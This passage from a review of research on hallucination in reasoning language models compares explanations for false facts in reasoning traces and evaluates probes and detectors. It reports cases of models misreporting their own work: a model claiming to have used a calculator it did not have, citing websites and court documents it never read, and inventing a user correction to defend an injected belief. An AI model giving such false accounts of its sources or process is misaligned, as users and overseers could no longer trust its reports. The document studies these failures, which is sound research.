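In a second model, PixelReasoner-7B, making this change only in divergent steps lowered one standard measure of invented objects from 22.0 to 15.4, while making it only in normal steps lowered the measure only to 21.8. But the change would have had little effect in normal steps whether or not digressions cause the errors, because the method counts a step as divergent when its entropy is above 0.5, and the formula hardly affects low-entropy words.

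Visual entropy also concerns a word's link to the picture rather than to the preceding text. The experiment shows that these models invent objects when they stop relying on the picture. All three views can explain that, since the model might be following an association, mistaking something it generated for something in the picture, or guessing.

### Longer reasoning and the decision to answer

If related statements in a trace activate false ones, a longer trace should create more chances for this to happen. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, made 14 models reason for longer on three sets of factual questions, without a search tool. They raised each model's effort setting or token budget, or added "Wait" when it would otherwise have stopped. They told all but two models to answer only when sure.

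Accuracy rose little or not at all for most models, and several gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for one of the DeepSeek-R1 models.

These changes came mainly from how often the models chose to answer. The share of wrong answers is the product of two rates:

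$$P(\text{wrong answer}) = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answers})$$

A model that answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong is right on 10% of all questions and wrong on 10%. If longer reasoning leads it to answer 40% of questions and it gets three quarters of those wrong, it is still right on 10% but wrong on 30%.

Something like this happened with gpt-oss-20b. On SimpleQA, 95.0% of its new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort, and the figure was above 85% on the other two question sets. The models that improved did so by declining more. When Grok-3 mini avoided an earlier error on SimpleQA, 93.1% of the time it said it didn't know the answer instead of giving the right one.

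This favours the guessing view, as does a test with a search tool. When GPT-5 mini could search, more reasoning cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, almost 20 times as much reasoning left its accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a related limit for facts that nobody can infer from other facts, such as birthdays. A model that processes its own output can extract what it has stored about such a fact but cannot add to that information.

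These figures count final answers, but a declined question can still have false facts in its trace. One question was when John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist in Toronto, became a Fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. The right answer is 1993. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b produced 2011, 2012 and 2014 before declining to answer. At high effort, it answered 2005. Both traces contain false dates, but only the second counts as a hallucination. The varying dates look like guesses, and the longer trace differs mainly in that the model gave one of them as its answer.

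It is also unclear why longer reasoning made the models more willing to answer. Related text may have activated a candidate, or repetition may have made it seem established, but Zhao and colleagues do not determine the cause. They did find that extra computation does not always have this effect. When five models each wrote up to 15 separate traces and gave the majority answer, wrong answers became less common for all five, falling by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. The growing text of a single trace might explain the difference, but so might the majority vote, which filters out answers on which the traces disagree.

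It also doesn't follow that reasoning is harmful overall. Wang and colleagues review several studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, but those models often differ in other ways too. When Zhao and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from almost none to low, its wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 24.5% to 14.9% and its accuracy doubled. Yu and colleagues examined 58 sources and found no matched comparison in which a method improved reasoning but made a model less factually reliable.

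### When the wrong answer appears and what follows it

Zhao and colleagues also recorded where gpt-oss-20b first mentioned the wrong answer it later gave. On SimpleQA, the first mention came 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. On FRAMES, a set of multi-step questions, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. They conclude that wrong answers appear earlier when the model reasons for longer.

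That is true only as a proportion of the trace. The high-effort traces on SimpleQA were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably came after roughly three times as much text. For example, 45.7% of the way through a 100-token trace is about token 46, while 17.2% of the way through an 800-token trace is about token 138. The figures are consistent with the activation view, because more related text came before the error. However, more than four fifths of a long trace typically came after the first mention of the wrong answer. That later text could not have prompted the answer, though it could have helped the model to settle on it.

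Much of this later text was invented support. In the long trace about Mylopoulos, the model first writes that the award came "maybe in 2005". It then writes that it remembers reading this, and cites a list of Fellows on the society's website and an entry in his CV, though it had access to neither. By the end it writes that it is "fairly sure". It also gives 2001 as the year the society named its first Fellows, which would rule out the right answer.

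Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked the amount of a bond that a Florida court set at $3,000 in 2006. It declined to answer with a small token budget, but with a larger one, its reasoning summary cited CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents as agreeing on $2 million.

Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. The monitoring view also predicts it, since on that view the model later mistakes its own guess for something it read. But the instruction to answer only when sure could produce the same text without any confusion about sources, because a model that has learned to give an answer might write whatever usually comes before a confident answer. The evidence for invented support is also limited to examples and how often the wrong answer recurs, and does not include a count of invented details.

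Another of their examples shows how a false premise can lead a model to reject a correct association. The question asks for the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. *Wonderlands* came out in 2022, so the earlier game is *Borderlands 2*, from 2012. In both the short and the long trace, gpt-oss-20b dates *Wonderlands* to 2024. In the short one, it repeatedly names *Borderlands 2*, with the right year, but rejects it because 2012 is not ten years before 2024. It never checks the 2024 date. In the long one, it chooses a game from 2014 and invents a villain for it, an alien spaceship called the Ark.

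### How false claims spread through reflection

In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed individual false claims through the traces of DeepSeek-R1. They asked about RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, because the documents contain the right answers. The model consistently gave wrong answers to 439 questions about simple facts, such as a document's author. Another 484 questions each contained three planted errors that it failed to correct. The control group was 500 questions that it answered correctly. Another model, under human supervision, split the traces into claims and labelled each one.

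| Average per trace | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Position of false claims | 11.5 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Reflections | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Hedging words | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |

In the traces with wrong answers, false claims came on average at about the 38th position of 53. The activation view predicts this because related statements accumulate as the trace grows. The monitoring view also predicts it, because later claims build on earlier errors. The average may overstate how late the errors come, since the longest traces contribute the most late claims.

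One trace shows how the two processes could combine. The model has to identify which document RFC 3866 replaced. RFC 3866 is about language tags in a directory system, but the model gives it a false title about email headers. It then considers RFCs 822, 1036 and 2822, which all deal with email or similar messages, and "quotes" a web page that supports the false title. The number 3866 has few associations, so the title looks like a guess or a mix-up between documents, whereas the later candidates are strongly linked to that title. Association may therefore explain what follows a false fact better than it explains the false fact itself, though this is only one trace.

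Some false claims in the traces came from the question, and the model produced others itself. It adopted 25.9% of the errors planted in the question and corrected or rejected the rest. In the same traces, it adopted 56.0% of the false claims it had produced itself. It sometimes recognised a planted error but still invented facts to make the question's premise work. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to agree with the prompt.

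The difference between 25.9% and 56.0% resembles the self-correction blind spot, in which models correct errors from other sources more readily than their own. This fits the monitoring view, but the two sets of errors also differed in content. The researchers chose the planted errors to contradict the documents, whereas the model's own errors were statements probable enough for it to generate.

Lu and colleagues argue that reflection, in which a model goes back over its own reasoning, raises its confidence in false claims without adding any support. Reflections were about twice as common in traces with wrong answers as in the control group. Those traces were longer, but the rate per claim was still about 1.5 times as high. However, the control questions called for explanations, while the questions with wrong answers called for names, dates and document numbers, so reflection could be more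 common when a model searches for a detail it hasn't learned. Lu and colleagues also judged confidence by reading the traces rather than measuring it. Hedging words such as "perhaps" more than doubled, which does not clearly indicate growing confidence.

They also measured uncertainty from the probabilities of words that would change a claim's meaning. This uncertainty was about 10% higher in the first third of the output than in the rest, even though false claims tended to come later. That fits poorly with the idea that false facts are guesses a model makes when it is most uncertain. But the figure averages over all the claims in each part, so it is weak evidence about the false ones.

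Lu and colleagues tested whether corrections change the answer. In 40 traces, they inserted a true statement, worded to sound like the model's own thoughts, before, at or after the first false fact. A smaller model then continued from that point. The smaller model accepted 71.8% of the corrections, but the error was reversed by the end in only 22.5% of cases. Corrections near the start had more effect than later ones.

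Lu and colleagues interpret this as resistance to correction. A simpler explanation is that the smaller model often lacked the knowledge to answer. For example, correcting the title of RFC 3866 does not reveal which document it replaced. A model without that knowledge still has to guess after accepting the correction, as the third view predicts.

### Recovery from a false fact

More recent studies also find that models seldom challenge a false fact once it is in the trace. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) put false claims about a picture into models' reasoning. In 3,000 labelled traces, the models rarely questioned the claim, although they retained at least 74% of their attention to the picture in every test. In 12.0% of the traces counted for one model and 8.1% for another, the model settled on the false answer before returning to the right one.

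The result supports the monitoring view's claim that models rely too much on their own text. It does not show where false facts come from, since the researchers supplied them. It may not apply to reasoning without pictures, where models that recover from an inserted error usually point out the contradiction.

A false premise in the question can also lead a model to produce its own supporting text. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that reasoning made models 2 to 11% more accurate on average, but they still failed to challenge 37 to 70% of false claims when the question strongly presupposed them. The models recalled supporting evidence for both true and false claims. This would happen if a claim activates whatever agrees with it, but also if models have a habit of agreeing with users. The researchers also read 240 responses that supported false claims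 and found that the models had expressed doubt in 57% of them. The paper suggests that models backtrack less on facts than in mathematics, where a wrong step is easier to detect.

The clearest case of a model confusing its own ideas with the user's words is artificial. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers planted the concept "antibiotic" in a small model whose task was to write a haiku about a quark. When they warned it about the true topic, it wrote that the user had first asked about a quark and then corrected this to antibiotics, though the user had made no such correction. The model had invented a source for an idea whose real origin it could not identify. Ordinary false facts arise without researchers altering the model, so the example shows only that this kind of error is possible.

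*HIVE* (2026) studies how recovery varies with the position of the first hallucination. It groups traces by whether that hallucination comes early, in the middle or late, and compares the groups' accuracy. This can show how much an error at each point reduces accuracy, but not why the error appeared there.

### Separating association from rarity

A wrong answer that is strongly associated with the text is often also more famous than the right one. In an example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), a prompt describes Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist, and the model answers "Elon Musk". Musk shares a first name and a profession with Ganor, but he also appears far more often in training text. The error could come from these shared traits, from Musk's frequency in the training text, or from both.

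The types of error also change with the subject's fame. When Cheang and colleagues tested a Llama model, associated hallucinations made up about 1% of its errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. A study that ignored fame could therefore mistake the effects of fame for those of association.

Testing the same fact in two settings holds rarity fixed. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* asked a small Qwen model separately about the facts it had got wrong in its traces, and the model got most of them right. The result was similar when a second model judged the traces. Rarity cannot explain why the model got the same fact wrong in one setting and right in the other, though chance can explain some of the difference, because a model that is right half the time will often succeed on a second attempt.

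The researchers also added irrelevant conditions from the same subject area to mathematics problems. The Qwen model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% on an easy set and from 78.0% to 71.2% on a harder one. Surrounding text clearly affects accuracy, but this does not show that association is the reason, because the added conditions also made the problems longer and more confusing. A comparison with conditions of equal length from an unrelated subject would have helped separate these explanations. Both tests used mathematical problems, where "facts" are often rules or intermediate results.

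Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, come closest to separating association from fame. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists except for one decisive detail, and asked models to choose between the two names. In their example, a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model that follows the link between relativity and Einstein will wrongly choose Einstein.

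Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The researchers also asked about the decisive facts in separate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, chose wrongly in 23.9% of cases, and in 60.7% of those it answered both separate questions correctly. As in the Qwen tests, the model often failed to use facts it could give when asked separately. Its error rate fell to 0.2% when the prompt included full profiles of the scientists.

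All the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. For Claude with little reasoning, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models follow specific associations, such as the link between a person and an award, rather than a general preference for famous names.

Another explanation is that a model knows more about famous people, so it can more easily tell when the decisive detail rules one of them out. Errors would then be most common when the wrong scientist is obscure, as the third view predicts. Hu and colleagues measured how famous each scientist was, but not how rare each decisive fact was or how strongly the description was linked to each name.

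More reasoning also reduced these errors in some models. On questions where Claude knew both facts, its error rate fell from 19.0% to 2.6% at a higher reasoning setting. The rate should have risen if traces mainly added misleading associations. Writing out the facts about each scientist probably helped Claude use them, which resembles factual priming. The benefit was small for GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made slightly more errors.

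In a second test, Hu and colleagues took misleading cues from a large collection of human word associations, so the links existed before any model made an error. Psychologists use the same kind of independent measure for DRM lists. The researchers used the cues to write 500 everyday questions. A typical one is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. "50 metres" suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Gemini answered 3.6% of the questions wrongly, and a DeepSeek model 36.4%. Because all the questions had strong cues, with no matching questions that had weak ones, the test cannot show that stronger associations cause more errors.

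Both tests also count wrong answers rather than false statements in traces. No published study appears to measure how strongly each statement in a trace is linked to the text before it and test whether this predicts which statements are false when the facts are equally rare.

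## Can a model's internal states tell recall from association?

A model's internal states often show whether it knows much about the subject of a question, but they are far less reliable for showing whether it has recalled the right fact. Probes can therefore detect many guesses about obscure people. It would probably be hard to use them to distinguish a mistaken "Chicago" from a correct "Honolulu" in a trace about Obama's birthplace.

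### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues sorted false answers by testing whether they depended on the person named in the prompt. They took 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had two base models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, complete sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The facts covered only fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, so the paper's example of Obama's birthplace was not among those tested.

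For each answer, they ran the model a second time and blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name. What the model had learned about that person could then hardly affect the next word. They compared the model's probabilities with and without the block, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v P_v \ln\frac{P_v}{M_v} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v Q_v \ln\frac{Q_v}{M_v}, \qquad M_v = \frac{P_v + Q_v}{2}$$

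Here $P_v$ is the probability of token $v$ without the block and $Q_v$ is its probability with it. The divergence is 0 if the block changes nothing and 0.69 if no token has a nonzero probability in both cases. As an invented example, suppose the block cuts the probability of the model's answer from 80% to 10%. If all other answers are treated as a single alternative, the divergence is 0.28. A cut from 30% to 25% gives a divergence of only 0.002.

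The researchers then averaged the divergence over all the correct answers. A false answer with a divergence above that average counted as an associated hallucination, and any other false answer counted as unassociated. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral's figures were similar. The balance shifted with the person's popularity, which the researchers measured by monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page:

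| LLaMA-3-8B | All people | Least popular | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 29% | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 11% | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 60% | 94% | 34% |
| Associated share of all errors | 16% | 1% | 29% |

So even for the most popular people, about seven in ten errors did not depend strongly on what the model had learned about them. This suggests that most errors on these questions were guesses.

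The 16% depends on a strict threshold, however, which is the average score of the correct answers. Unless those scores are heavily skewed, about half of the correct answers fall below it. An error that relied on the person just as much as those answers did would count as unassociated. If the scores of errors that draw on knowledge of the person had the same distribution as those of correct answers, such errors would make up nearly a third of all errors, about twice the share the test found.

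The label may also cover errors that are not intrusions. A model that names "Giovanni" as the father of someone with an Italian name relies on the name, but it may not have recalled anything about the person. Cheang and colleagues left out questions such as citizenship because models can often guess the answer from a name, but a model could guess a parent's name the same way. Their test also measures only links to the person in the question, not whether an earlier sentence in a trace made the false answer more likely.

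### What associated errors share with correct answers

Inside the models, associated errors looked much like correct answers. In LLaMA, the vector representing the subject was about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors in the middle layers. Attention also carried a strong signal from the subject to the last position for both correct answers and associated errors.

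Unassociated errors also differed from correct answers in their representations at the last position. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when representations point in the same direction, was about 0.2 between pairs of correct answers and between pairs of associated errors. It was about 0.5 between pairs of unassociated errors, probably because little information about the person had reached that position and the shared wording of the question dominated. On a separation score where 0 means two groups overlap and 1 means they separate cleanly, unassociated errors and correct answers scored 0.40, while associated errors and correct answers scored 0.002.

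Part of this similarity follows from how the researchers labeled the errors. They classed errors as associated when blocking attention from the subject changed them, so strong attention from the subject in those errors is expected, as they acknowledge. As an independent check, they corrupted the representations of the subject and of the last position instead. Both changes strongly affected correct answers and associated errors, but affected unassociated errors much less.

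The subject check is only partly independent of the labels, because a corrupted subject representation affects the answer mainly through the same attention that the labels depend on. The link with popularity is better evidence, since page views come from outside the model. It shows that the label tracks something real, but this could be familiarity with the person rather than a specific false association.

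### How well probes detect each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors each time. These are the AUROC scores for LLaMA, where 0.5 is chance:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's representation | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Last position's representation | 0.69 | 0.93 |
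| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.46 to 0.63 for associated errors and 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones. Asking the same question five times and measuring agreement also worked less well for associated errors, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84 for unassociated ones, because the models tended to repeat the associated errors.

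The last row of the table shows that page views alone detected unassociated errors almost as well as the internal states did. A successful probe may therefore be detecting, in large part, how obscure the person is.

The low score for answer probability also comes partly from the labels. Blocking the subject tends to change a confident answer more than a hesitant one, so the test selects confident errors, whose probabilities look like those of correct answers.

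The score of 0.69 for the last position could mean that the model's states contain some information about truth, but it could also come from how the groups were selected. Every associated error had an above-average divergence, while many correct answers were below the average. If half of the correct answers were below it and the other half matched the errors, a probe that detected only dependence on the subject would score $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. The selection probably does not explain the whole result, because the attention probe, which should detect that dependence most directly, scored only 0.58. Repeating the comparison with only the correct answers above the average would show whether it does.

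Refusal training similarly taught LLaMA to recognise unfamiliar people but not its own false associations. When the researchers trained it to refuse the questions behind unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It also refused 28% of the questions behind associated errors, but this was no more than the 29.5% it refused of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it to refuse the questions behind associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

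These results all come from short completions by two base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Neither model wrote a reasoning trace, and a trace might help a model detect a conflict between "Chicago" and other facts it has recalled.

### Familiar names and the decision to answer

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal features that track whether a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an item as "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong.

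Across all four types, some features were active almost only for known items and others almost only for unknown ones. A known-item feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and an unknown-item feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that worked best across types were in the middle layers.

These features affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-item feature in a chat version of the smaller Gemma model, it refused almost every question and could refuse even one about a famous player. Strengthening the known-item feature could make it invent facts about a player who does not exist. Random features did not have the same effect. However, the changes were about twice the size of the model's normal internal state, and their effects were weaker in larger models.

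The unknown-item feature also reduced attention from the last position to the name, especially in the parts of the network that extract facts. Cheang and colleagues blocked this same route to label errors. A model that recognises a name therefore sends more information along it, whether the model's answer is true or false. This would explain why associated errors involve famous people and look like recall.

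A 2025 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes how recognition can lead to a false answer. The researchers traced which features influenced one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features was active by default when a user asked a question, and features for known names and known answers suppressed it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays, the model said it could not tell. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, it named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

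The researchers then examined a false answer that Claude gave without any intervention. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper he did not write. The known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about a less well-known author.

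The ImageNet paper is as clear an associative error as "Chicago", since it is in Karpathy's field and far better known than most of his papers. The article calls it a reasonable guess, and both descriptions may be right. Recognising the name may have made the model willing to answer, while association made this paper a likely answer. The weaker activity of the known-answer features might distinguish such an error from true recall, but this is a single case. The article also reports that activating the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so its account of the mechanism is incomplete.

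The same article includes two examples from written reasoning. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers could trace it computing the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no sign of a calculation, though they could not rule out one that their method missed. Tracing can therefore sometimes distinguish a guess from a computed step when the text presents both with equal confidence. The researchers have not shown that it can distinguish a guessed fact from a recalled one.

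A later study, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), looked for a feature specific to false answers. It gave three models 784 questions and trained probes on their internal states from just before they began to answer. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe predicted whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly 16.3 percentage points more accurately than predictions based on the question's wording and other features. The gain was 7.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B and too small to be reliable in Llama 3.2 3B.

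Kazei found directions in Qwen's internal state that made the model start a reply like a refusal. Only about a third of those replies became refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its internal state, worked equally well. Pushing the state in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but did not change correct answers. The directions therefore seem to control how the reply begins rather than what the model knows.

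Kazei found no single feature in Qwen for wrong answers themselves. They looked like the model's ordinary attempts to answer, but without the fact. This agrees with Cheang and colleagues' finding that false associations use normal recall mechanisms, although Kazei did not separate associated errors from guesses.

### Drift towards the wrong neighbourhood

Even if true and false recall end in similar internal states, the paths to those states might differ. At each layer, *Distributional Semantics Tracing* finds the words that best match the representation at the answer's position. It then maps which ideas support which by replacing the parts of the prompt that most support one word and measuring how far the probability of another falls.

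To measure drift, the researchers divide the matching words into those that fit the intended meaning and those that fit a competing one. The contextual alignment score is the share of the total match that belongs to the intended meaning:

$$\text{CAS} = \frac{\sum_{v \in \text{intended}} |a(v)|}{\sum_{v \in \text{all}} |a(v)|}$$

Here $a(v)$ is the cosine similarity between the representation and word $v$. As an invented example, suppose a prompt is about a river bank and the similarities are 0.3 for "river", 0.2 for "water", and 0.1 each for "money" and "finance". The score is 0.5 divided by 0.7, or 0.71. The researchers treat a score below 0.8 as a sign that the competing meaning is taking over.

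In their example of this kind, the words in a small Qwen model's internal states were still mostly about rivers at layer 15. By layers 23 and 27, words about finance had replaced them, and the model answered as if the question were about a financial bank. The researchers see the same process when a model confuses Elon Ganor with Elon Musk, as its representation moves towards a group of ideas related to Musk.

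This is the closest we have to a direct observation of an intrusion. Errors were also much more common in test examples with low final-layer alignment scores (correlation −0.863). This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a transformer chooses its next word by comparing its final representation with every word in the vocabulary, which is almost what the score does. Like the selection margin, a low final-layer score mostly shows that the wrong candidate is ahead. A low score in the middle layers, before the outcome is clear, would be better evidence that drift precedes the error.

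The method also requires someone to know the intended meaning in advance, so it can only describe errors that are already known. The main tests, which used questions about ambiguous words and models with about a billion parameters or fewer, show that a common meaning can displace the one the context calls for. They do not show how to distinguish such a shift from a guess when a model has to supply a person's birthplace and the prompt contains no clue to it.

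### Detectors that work step by step

Most of these experiments examine only a single answer, but Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on every step of a trace. For *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they collected more than 10,000 traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and treated each sentence as a step. They averaged the internal states of the tokens in each sentence, giving more weight to later tokens, and trained the probe to predict whether the sentence introduced something false or unsupported.

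The probe's AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.93, depending on the model. In LLaMA it fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the trace to 0.82 in the last third. With a fixed threshold, however, the probe found only about a third of the false steps early in a trace and more than 80% of those near the end. Early errors are rarer, and the signal for them is weaker. The weak early detection matters for explaining the origin of false facts, because later false statements may only repeat or build on the first one.

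The step labels are another problem. Claude 4.5 assigned them under instructions that took account of whether the final answer was right, and people checked only a sample. Steps in traces that ended in a wrong answer may therefore have been more likely to be labelled false, so a probe could score well partly by recognising hard questions. More than 70% of LLaMA's traces ended in a wrong answer, so many of the questions were hard for it.

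Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, tried to find the first error by looking for an abrupt change in the model's internal state from one step to the next. They built two detectors, a teacher and a student. The teacher needs labels showing which steps are correct, even at test time, so it only shows how strong the signal could be. The student is trained to imitate the teacher using only the internal states.

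When Alvarez and Baheri trained and tested the student on the same language model, its AUROC was about 0.94. On a different language model, its AUROC was between 0.33 and 0.59, which is close to chance or worse. On question sets not seen in training, it was between 0.51 and 0.63. On one set of mathematics problems, the student located the first error in only 34.4% of traces, compared with 46.3% for a simple measure of uncertainty about the next token. The student seems to have learned patterns specific to a particular model and question set more than a general sign of error.

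Alvarez and Baheri also count every step after the first error as wrong, even if what it states is true. A detector can therefore score well by recognizing that a trace already contains an error. They point out that no method of this kind is sure to find an error whose internal states look the same as those of correct steps, and Cheang and colleagues describe associated errors in this way.

A detector that appears to evaluate the reasoning may instead be responding to the final answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests for this. FORCE replaces the final answer in every trace with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged. REMOVE deletes the steps that state the answer. After either change, a detector that evaluates the reasoning should still separate the traces that originally ended in wrong answers from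 those that ended in right ones.

Several well-known detectors failed. On difficult science questions, with traces from Gemma 3 27B, RACE scored 0.24 under FORCE and 0.59 under REMOVE. A method that measures agreement in meaning between samples scored exactly 0.50 under FORCE on mathematics problems for all five models, which suggests that it compared little except the answers. The researchers' method, TRACT, was much more stable. It uses simple features of the text, such as whether hedging increases and whether different traces use the same words. But it discards the answer steps before calculating them, so its stability resulted largely from its design, and on some tasks it did no better than chance.

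These tests covered detectors that read text, not probes on internal states, and used tasks in mathematics, science, causal reasoning and object tracking. Lu, Pan and colleagues' step probe cannot read the final answer directly, because it uses only the model's state at the current sentence, which cannot contain text the model has not yet written. The answer could still have influenced the probe through its training labels. Alvarez and Baheri's student processes the whole trace before it scores any step, so it could use the answer directly. FORCE and REMOVE would be a natural way to check whether it does.

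### What a probe score can establish

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000 for a simple probe on three models and four question sets, far higher than the scores for associated errors. This does not contradict Cheang and colleagues, because the tasks differ. One of the sets, FEVER, consists of claims that people wrote. A model that reads a false claim is not recalling one, so a probe that works on FEVER may fail on the model's own errors.

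High scores can also come from how researchers built a test. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared detectors that use internal states and found that five were close to chance on every set. DRIFT and SAPLMA did better, averaging about 0.88 on one benchmark across twelve models, but DRIFT scored only 0.729 on TruthfulQA. So internal states contain a usable signal, but a single good result on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence for it.

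Even a reliable signal may not come from the process that produced the statement. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detected hallucinations from the internal states of a separate "observer" model. The observer only read the text, so its states cannot record whether the model that wrote it recalled, guessed or confused anything. The detection must rely on the text itself or on information about the subject stored in the observer. A successful probe on the writing model's own states may rely on the same information.

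Features of the question can also predict whether a model will answer correctly. Kazei compared each probe with simple classifiers that used only such features, including the question's length, its subject area and any year it mentioned. For Qwen, the internal state added only 2.4 percentage points to these predictions, which was within the margin of error, and on obscure questions it did slightly worse than the simple classifiers. For Llama 3.2 3B, the internal state added more than 20 points on two other question sets. Most of that advantage remained when Kazei trained the probe on one set of questions and tested it on another.

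Llama's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently but wrongly, and the reports on Qwen and Gemma describe no such training. Such training may therefore create an internal signal of correctness that other models lack. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in a chat model that separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. The feature was active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause remains under investigation. Neither study shows whether its signal works for false associations as well as for missing knowledge, and Cheang and colleagues found the largest difference between these two kinds of error.

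A probe can only learn the distinction that its labels make. A probe trained on labels of "true" and "false" cannot learn to separate an intrusion from a guess, or a guess from a statement whose source the model has lost. Probes that detect whether a model has used its memory or a document have the same limit. Cheang and colleagues' labels come closest to separating recall from association, but they measure whether an answer depends on the subject, and both correct memories and false associations do.

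When a trace contains a false fact, a weak response to the subject's name is reasonable evidence of a guess. A strong response makes it less likely that the model lacks information about the subject, but it doesn't identify the source of the error. "Chicago" might come from Obama's general link to the city, from earlier sentences about his career there, or from a suggestion that the model later treated as settled, and the internal state could look much the same in each case.

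## Tests that could tell the three explanations apart

Researchers can test why a model wrote "Chicago" by changing the conditions and seeing whether that answer becomes more or less common. The simplest change is to reword the question, but this only shows whether the model can produce the right fact. To find out why it gave the wrong one, researchers have to change the trace itself.

### Asking the same question in ten ways

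Kim and colleagues take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again in other words that add no hints. They also vary the instruction (for example, asking for a concise answer) and how randomly the model picks its words. If $c_0$ is the original prompt and $V$ is the set of variations, each wrongly answered question gets one of three labels:

| Label | Answers across $c_0$ and $V$ |
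|---|---|
| Semantic illusion (SI) | Correct at least once |
| Expressed uncertainty (UNK) | Never correct, but the model admits doubt at least once |
| Confabulation (CF) | Never correct, and the model never admits doubt |

Testing more variations can move a question out of the CF group but never into it, so the CF share is an upper limit on the share of facts the model cannot retrieve.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on general-knowledge questions. They wrote 30 wordings of each question and compared the labels from smaller sets with those from all 30. With about ten wordings, agreement (Cohen's kappa) reached about 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across different randomness settings, Llama gave identical text only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

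When the prompt did not invite the models to express doubt, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty (UNK). When the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So the models would admit doubt about most of the errors that no wording corrected, as the guessing view predicts. However, an error is labelled UNK even if the model admits doubt in only one of many attempts.

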